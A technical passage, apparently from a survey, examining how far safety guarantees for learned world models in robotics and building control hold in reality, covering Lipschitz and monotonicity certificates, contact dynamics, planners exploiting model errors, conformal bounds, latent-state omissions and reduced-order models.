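Robots that walk or handle objects have a similar problem whenever surfaces meet. Suppose an object is falling at 3 metres per second and the model predicts its velocity 0.01 seconds later. If the object starts more than 3 centimetres above the floor, it is still falling at about the same speed. If it starts lower, it has landed and, assuming it doesn't bounce, its velocity is zero. Even if this change is spread over a millimetre of starting height, the slope is 3/0.001, or 3,000 per second.

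A model with a certified Lipschitz constant of 10 can change its prediction by only 0.01 metres per second over that millimetre, so it must be wrong by almost 1.5 metres per second at one end. Here a small certified L_f is evidence that the model has smoothed away the impact, whereas for a heated building it may simply reflect the physics.

Assuming the correct L_F doesn't help much either. One millimetre from a recording with an error of 0.01, the nearest-data bound is 0.01 + (10 + 3,000) × 0.001 = 3.02, which is larger than the jump. An engineer could instead assume separate Lipschitz constants for motion before and after contact, and treat any state near the boundary as possibly belonging to either. Monotonicity can also hold across a jump. In this example, starting higher never raises the next velocity, so recordings from above and below a state still bracket its next velocity.

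Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) show in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* that stiffness makes the dynamics harder to learn. They trained 100 networks to predict the velocity of a mass falling onto a springy floor, and another 100 for a floor 25 times as stiff. The stiffer floor raised the mean squared error against the true dynamics by 413%. They attribute this partly to deep learning's tendency to find the smoothest function that fits the data. Spectral normalisation, one way to keep L_f small, strengthens that tendency.

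They also simulated a 10-centimetre cube tumbling on floors of three stiffnesses. With the hardest floor, the networks needed about 100 times as much data for long-term predictions, and their test error stayed well above their training error. Even so, the cube sank about 12 millimetres into that floor, much further than most real objects would. The floor's stiffness is comparable to the default in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, so a model that predicts a simulated robot well may do worse on a real one.

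Smoothing can nevertheless improve control. *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (Moore, Lee and Chen, 2026) limits the product bound of a model for a four-legged robot to give the planner useful gradients, though this makes the model less physically accurate. Combined with a training loss that tolerates occasional large errors, this limit reduced the total cost by 10% to 50% on easier tasks. On some harder ones, it raised the number of successful runs from zero to five out of five. Simulators involve the same compromise. The contact model in *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) lets forces act slightly before objects touch, and making contact stiffer brings the model closer to rigid physics but makes its derivatives more sensitive.

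An architecture designed for contact can do much better than a general one. *WorldContact* (2026) compares models that predict how shopping bags move when a robot handles them. In the three existing models' predictions, 10% to 25% of the bag's contact area passed into whatever the bag touched, compared with 0.35% for a model that corrects such overlaps as part of each prediction.

### Why planners find the model's errors

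A planner chooses the actions with the lowest predicted cost, which is the true cost plus the model's error. It therefore favours plans whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans have the same true cost, and the errors in their predicted costs are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. On average, the chosen plan's predicted cost will be about 0.32 below its true cost. An error in a rare state can thus matter far more during planning than in a test on recorded data.

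Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect by executing a planner's current plan after every round of its search. The planner, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences per round and concentrates the next round around the best 30. On a task that requires moving through a door in a wall, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. In 7 of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them.

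Keeping the actions within the range of the training data reduced these losses from 52% to 37% on the wall task but made no difference on a task with a robot arm and a cube, where the failing plans combined ordinary actions in ways the model mispredicted. The predicted final states didn't reveal the problem, because nearly all were as close to the training data as real ones. Tian and colleagues got better results with a second network that infers the actions from the predicted states and penalises plans whose actions don't match. This raised success on the wall task from 39% to 76%, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular plan will work.

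Contact is again a clear example. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a model predicted that a cube would attach itself to the arm even when the gripper missed it. A better search cannot correct this error. Retraining on the failures raised the success rate on harder problems from 83% to 89% for this model and from 67% to 85% for another. *Back on Track* (2026) keeps the search close to an existing controller's actions and finds that this reduces the exploitation of model errors but does not eliminate it.

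Planners that follow the model's gradients don't necessarily overestimate their future reward more than planners that only sample. In Younger's tests, every planner overestimated its reward, and the gradient-based planner with a sampled start did so by about as much as the sampling planners.

An error bound that holds at every input in a region, such as the one Knuth and colleagues use, still applies to whichever plan the planner chooses there, unlike a bound on the average error.

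### What conformal guarantees cover

Conformal prediction bounds the model's error without assuming anything about the slope of F. If we measure the error on 99 new transitions and sort the results from smallest to largest, the error on the next transition will be no larger than the 90th with a probability of at least 90%. This requires only that the 100 transitions be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

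The 90% is an average over transitions like those in the calibration data and needn't hold in any particular state. If the model is badly wrong in 1% of transitions, the guarantee can still be valid, but the error will exceed the limit every time if a planner always chooses those transitions. The guarantee doesn't cover the planner's choices because they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data.

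Recalibrating on transitions that the planner produces solves this for that planner. But if the engineer then adds the new error limit to the planner as a constraint, the planner's choices change, and the calibration data again fail to match the transitions it produces.

Chandra, Navneet and colleagues (2026) relax the exchangeability assumption for traffic forecasts in *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the dependence between observations fades over time, leave a six-hour gap between calibration and testing, and adjust the intervals after each miss. Their theorem limits the long-run share of outcomes that fall outside the intervals, but any individual forecast can still be wrong. For the world model that controls the traffic lights, they calculate how much error their safety argument permits and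 compare it with the average relative error on held-out transitions. Individual transitions can exceed the permitted error even when the average is well below it, and a controller may favour actions that lead to those transitions.

### The dispute over guarantees about reality

The guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues propose hold only relative to a world model. So the dispute is over whether anyone can justify such a model well enough for the guarantees to matter outside the model.

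The argument in favour is that the model can be conservative without being accurate. It can predict a set of states that contains the real next state, such as a set-membership range or a monotone bracket, and the verifier can then prove safety for every state in the set. This makes the assumptions explicit, so engineers can compare them with known physics. The system can also check them against each new transition and switch to a simpler backup controller if the real next state falls outside the predicted set.

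One objection is that the guarantee assumes the predicted set contains the real next state. This is a claim about the world, and the spike argument applies to it too. Monitoring reveals that the assumption is false only after the real system has violated it, and by then a robot may already have hit someone. Caution can also make the guarantee useless, because near an impact the predicted set must include both contact and no contact, and the verifier may have to reject every plan. A powerful planner that searches for plans the verifier will accept may also find the rare cases where the assumption is false, just as current planners find errors in f.

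How far engineers can close the gap depends on what they know about F before collecting data. For a heated building, they can derive both the slopes and the signs from the equations for heat flow, and a few well-chosen experiments can then cover many states. For a robot that handles unfamiliar objects, they have no comparable equations, and the slope may have no useful limit. The guarantee from Knuth and colleagues falls between these cases. It needs no equations for F, but they demonstrated it only in simulation, and about 7% of the time one of the estimates behind it may be too low.

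## Latent states and variables the model leaves out

So far, the harm score has been a function of the model's state, but many harms depend on details the state leaves out. A model that predicts a room's average temperature has no variable for the temperature of a cable behind a cabinet, so even a perfect prediction of the average can miss a fire.

### Different details, same model state

Let s be a detailed state, such as the temperature at every point in the room, and let φ(s) be the model's coarser state, such as the average. The model computes f(φ(s), u). If two detailed states s and t have the same average, then φ(s) = φ(t), and the Lipschitz inequality becomes

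‖f(φ(s), u) − f(φ(t), u)‖ ≤ L_f · 0.

This holds for every function, so it gives no information about how s and t differ. Monotonicity reduces in the same way to f(x, u) ≤ f(x, u). Both certificates compare different coarse states. Each point of a grid in the model's own variables still stands for many detailed states, however fine the grid is. For example, an average air temperature of 25 degrees hardly limits the hottest point, because 99% of the air could be at 24 degrees and 1% at 124.

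Leaving out details also makes some prediction error unavoidable. Two rooms with the same average temperature now may have different averages an hour later, because the warm air in one is next to a window. If the later averages are 0.4 degrees apart, a model that receives only the current average must be wrong by at least 0.2 degrees for one of the rooms. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) deals with this by predicting a set of possible next states instead of a single one.

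### When a coarse bound limits the harm

Let h(s) now be the harm score of a detailed state. For each coarse state x, choose a reference state s_x, and suppose that every detailed state that can occur with x lies within a distance ρ of it. If h changes by at most L_h per unit of distance, then

h(s) ≤ h(s_x) + L_h·ρ.

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) calls the largest gap between the reference state and the others the fiber defect, and proves a bound of this form for it. The bound only needs L_h to hold between detailed states that share a coarse state.

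Suppose the temperature changes by at most 0.5 degrees per metre and no two points in the room are more than 6 metres apart. Temperature varies continuously, so some point is exactly at the average. If a certificate limits the average to 25 degrees, the hottest point is at most 25 + 0.5 × 6 = 28 degrees. In the formula, the reference state is a room at 25 degrees throughout, ρ is 3 degrees and L_h is 1. A tighter bound replaces the 6 metres with the average distance from the hottest point to the rest of the room. In a narrow corridor 6 metres long, that distance is at most 3 metres, so the bound falls to 26.5 degrees.

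The certificate provides only the figure of 25. The limit on the gradient has to come from physics or measurement, and that limit would be wrong next to an overheating wire.

Monotonicity can bound the harm without the gradient. If harm h(x, v) never falls as an omitted variable v rises, and v can't exceed v_max, then h(x, v) ≤ h(x, v_max). For example, suppose the temperature inside a cabinet rises with the room's temperature and with the power its equipment draws, and a fuse limits that power to 300 watts. If the cabinet reaches 37 degrees at 300 watts in a room at 25, it will be no hotter at any lower power or room temperature. The engineer can use this bound without knowing how steeply the temperature rises, provided the fuse reliably limits the power.

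### Hidden variables that grow

The distance ρ also has to stay bounded as the system runs. Mootz and colleagues prove that it does if the hidden variables contract. Suppose the size of these variables is at most V₀ at the start, differences between them shrink at a rate of at least a, and outside influences push them by at most κ per unit of time. Their size then never exceeds V₀ + κ/a, so two detailed states with the same coarse state are at most 2(V₀ + κ/a) apart. For V₀ = 1, κ = 2 and a = 0.5, the distance is at most 10.

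If the hidden variables grow instead, there may be no valid margin. Mootz and colleagues show this with a cart that moves back and forth to balance a pole. Their coarse state contains the pole's angle and angular speed but leaves out the cart. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is, so a model of the pole can be exact. In two simulated runs, the pole moved identically and the controller applied identical forces, but the carts started at different positions and speeds. One cart ran off the track after 1.8 seconds, and the other ran off the opposite end after 9 seconds. A monitor that receives only the coarse state and the actions could not distinguish the two runs.

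A growing hidden variable is less of a problem if its effect on harm plateaus, because a finite margin can then cover the worst case.

### From latent units to physical units

Many world models learn their coarse state. An encoder E turns an observation into a latent state, f predicts the next latent state, and some models have a decoder D that turns latent states back into observations or physical quantities. An error of 0.01 in latent units has no fixed physical size, because dividing every latent variable by 100 and multiplying by 100 in the decoder makes all latent errors 100 times smaller without changing any physical prediction.

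To convert a Lipschitz bound, the engineer also needs the constants of the encoder and decoder, L_E and L_D. Over T steps, the constant from the observation to the decoded prediction is at most

L_D · L_f^T · L_E.

If L_E and L_D are both 5 and L_f is 0.9, the bound for one step is 22.5, even though the latent model contracts. The bound for 50 steps is 0.13, because L_f is multiplied in at every step, while L_E and L_D are multiplied in only once.

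This bound applies only to the model's output. Suppose the predicted latent state is within δ of the real state's code, and decoding that code recovers the real state to within r. Then the decoded prediction is within L_D·δ + r of the real state. The engineer can certify the decoder's Lipschitz constant L_D from its weights, but r must hold at every state the system can reach. If two reachable states have the same code, they decode to the same output, so r must be at least half the distance between them.

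A small L_E doesn't show that the encoder has kept the important variables. An encoder that maps every observation to zero has L_E = 0, and its next latent state is perfectly predictable. For a model without a decoder, the engineer needs a lower bound on the encoder's sensitivity. If the codes of any two states differ by at least m times the distance between the states, then states whose codes are δ apart are at most δ/m apart.

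Training doesn't usually guarantee such a limit. JEPAs are models trained to predict latent states instead of pixels, with a safeguard against mapping every input to the same latent state. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) points out that the latent states can vary enough to satisfy this safeguard while leaving out the unstable motions that a controller needs to correct.

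Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that under strong assumptions one kind of JEPA recovers all the true variables, up to a rotation or reflection. The variables must be independent and Gaussian, and each must follow the same kind of noisy linear dynamics. A rotation preserves Euclidean Lipschitz constants but may not preserve monotonicity. If two separate rooms keep 0.9 and 0.1 of their temperature each hour, the map from current to next temperatures is monotone. After a 45-degree rotation of the coordinates, though, raising either new variable by 1 can lower the next value of the other by 0.4. When training meets the theorem's conditions only approximately, the guarantee limits the average squared error, so the learned representation can still be badly wrong in rare states.

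### Certificates on learned codes

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, show when a barrier certificate for the latent model also holds for the real system. They compare the encoding of the real next state with the model's prediction from the current encoding. If the two never differ by more than γ, and the certificate has Lipschitz constant L, the certificate's condition must hold with a margin of Lγ. The certified region must also exclude every latent state that an unsafe physical state maps to. In the cart-pole example, this rules out all latent states, because the cart could be off the track at any pole angle.

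Mootz and colleagues add the fiber defect as a second margin. They trained 60 small encoders for the cart and pole, half of them with an extra loss that rewarded keeping the cart's position in the latent state. On a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its ends, the extra loss reduced the median estimated defect from 0.80 to 0.03, though the latent prediction error was slightly higher on average. After subtracting both margins, some estimated safe region remained for 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the extra loss and for none of the 29 usable encoders trained without it. The margins are estimated from samples, so they don't certify the encoders, but the results show that a low prediction error is a poor indicator of whether a latent certificate will transfer.

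Sometimes the observation itself lacks the variable. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax passed 72°C. With a world model trained on colour and infrared images, the robot's safety filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. With colour images alone, it failed in 85% of trials. A simple classifier using the latent code of the colour image was 87% accurate, but only 63% accurate when safe and unsafe cases were weighted equally.

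Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, point out that a better encoder can recover information the first one dropped, but not information the camera never recorded. They divide latent states and actions into cells and measure the fraction of safe transitions that share a cell with an unsafe one. To reject every unsafe action in the data, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse at least that fraction of safe actions. In their navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the lowest fraction of the three designs they compared. Its filter, which used a classifier instead of cells, also refused the fewest safe actions.

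Harm scores computed from latent states often have a large L_h too. Engineers usually train them as classifiers on images labelled safe or unsafe, so the score jumps at the boundary between the two. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) penalise steep slopes in the score during training. They also prove that the Lipschitz constant of the long-term safety value is at most a fixed multiple of the score's, if the dynamics don't spread states apart too fast.

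### DeepMDP and Deep SPI

If the harm is part of the reward, accurate latent predictions do limit how different two merged states can be. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) trains an encoder to minimize both the error in the predicted reward and the distance between the predicted latent state and the code of the real next state. Two states with the same code receive the same predicted reward, so if that prediction is accurate for both, their real rewards must be similar.

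Let ℓ_R and ℓ_P be the largest values of the two losses over all states and actions, and let γ now be the discount on later rewards. For the same action, and the same policy afterwards, the expected total rewards from two states with the same code differ by at most

2(ℓ_R + γK_V·ℓ_P) / (1 − γ).

Here K_R and K_P are the Lipschitz constants of the latent reward and transition models, and K_V = K_R/(1 − γK_P) limits how fast the predicted total changes across the latent space. Gelada and colleagues assume that K_P is below 1/γ. For γ = 0.95, K_R = K_P = 1 and losses of 0.01, the difference is at most 8. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 20, so the bound is loose even when the losses are small. The bound also doesn't cover harms that don't affect the reward. For example, if every state earns the same reward, an encoder that merges them all has zero loss.

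No data set gives the largest loss over all states, so Gelada and colleagues also prove results for local losses, which are averages over the states a policy visits. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, note that the local bound for a pair of states requires dividing by how often the policy visits each state. That frequency is usually zero in a continuous state space, which makes the bound undefined.

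*Deep SPI* extends the local results to a policy that is still changing. Merging two states may be harmful under the new policy even if it was harmless under the old one. Suppose the agent reaches one state 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, and both have the same code. A new action has a reward of 2 in the first state and −200 in the second. The agent can't choose differently in the two states, so taking the new action adds 1.98 to the average reward from the first state and subtracts 2 from the second, a net loss of 0.02. If the old policy rarely tries the action, its data give the encoder little training signal to separate the states.

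Delgrange and colleagues therefore limit how much the policy may change in one update. The new policy may multiply the probability of any action by less than 1/γ, which allows a rise of about 1% when γ = 0.99. Under this limit, the local losses measured with the old policy give a bound on the difference between the new policy's expected reward in the model and in the environment. Another theorem bounds the difference in value between states with similar codes. This bound holds with a probability that increases as the losses fall.

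*Deep SPI*'s theorems assume Lipschitz constants for the latent model, and its experiments enforce them with norm-limited sorting networks. In a small maze shown as pixels, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, merged two cells that required different actions and scored about 4.8. *Deep SPI*'s algorithm kept them separate and scored about 8. The algorithm also outperformed PPO and *DeepMDP* overall on 57 Atari games, though a version that trained its policy inside the world model had a lower median score than both.

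"Safe" here means that the expected reward doesn't fall by more than a known amount, which is weaker than avoiding harm in every state. The practical algorithm also replaces the strict limit on policy changes with a penalty. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026), a later agenda for verifiable world models, describes existing estimates of the error from merging states as conservative and often tied to a fixed data distribution.

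### Conserving the wrong quantity

A similar problem affects models designed to obey conservation laws. Wang (2026), in *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?*, points out that a latent model can conserve a quantity it has learned while the physical energy drifts. In an extreme case, the learned quantity is always 1, whatever the system does.

Wang therefore decodes the latent state into positions and momenta and computes the energy from the known formula. The drift adds up from step to step, as in a model of physical variables, but encoding the first state and reading out the result also add errors. If those two errors are 0.2 and 0.1 and the drift is at most 0.05 per step, the total error stays within 1 for 14 steps.

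A learned quantity C can still help if some function g converts it to the decoded energy with an error of at most η. If C drifts by at most c per step and g has Lipschitz constant L_g, the decoded energy drifts by at most 2η + L_g·n·c over n steps. For a pendulum, a g with slopes between 0.24 and 0.61 gave a horizon of about five steps. A g that was only required to be monotone had slopes around 100, which reduced the horizon to zero.

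Building the structure of mechanics into the models didn't solve the problem. When given the true positions and momenta of two orbiting bodies, models with this structure gave a usable horizon in all five runs, and unconstrained models in none. With learned coordinates, the structured models did no better than unconstrained ones on a pendulum. In the orbit task, a structured model's learned energy changed by only 0.034 per step, but it no longer matched the real energy and angular momentum. Wang estimates the drift from calibration data, so these horizons depend on the data containing the worst cases.

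### Reduced-order physical models

Ghosh (2026) argues in *Reduced-Order Models* that reduced-order models, an older engineering approach, offer stronger error bounds than learned world models do. Both replace a detailed state with a few numbers, but for reduced-order models, engineers derive the reduction from known equations or from patterns measured in one particular system.

*Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems* (2016) bounds the difference between the outputs of a full model and a reduced model that omits some of its variables. The bound is the sum of one term for the initial state and one for the control inputs. If the reduced model's output stays further than this bound from every unsafe value, the full model is safe. Calculating the bound uses the full model's equations, which are usually unavailable for the variables a learned encoder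 discards.

Ghosh's main example is a data centre with about 100 temperature sensors. The model describes the temperature field with ten or fewer coefficients and reconstructs the temperature between the sensors, where a hot spot might be. Before each prediction, it gives an error bound of a few percent for conditions within the range of its data. Outside that range, the bound rises to roughly 10%, with larger errors at some points, and the model marks its predictions as reliable for at most tens of seconds ahead. Ghosh reports that the model reduced cooling energy by tens of percent in closed-loop tests.

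These bounds also depend on assumptions. The linear method's proof relies on the accuracy of its full equations, and the data-centre model relies on constants fitted by experiments at one site. Ghosh acknowledges that such models don't transfer to other sites and that a few linear patterns can't represent strongly nonlinear behaviour or sharp features carried along by a flow. Learned models can handle more of these cases, but Ghosh knows of none that provides a comparable bound before each prediction.

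Ghosh suggests using a learned model to propose actions and a reduced-order model to reject any whose effects it can't bound. The reduced-order model would still need to represent the harm, since one that tracked only the average temperature would miss the hot spot too.
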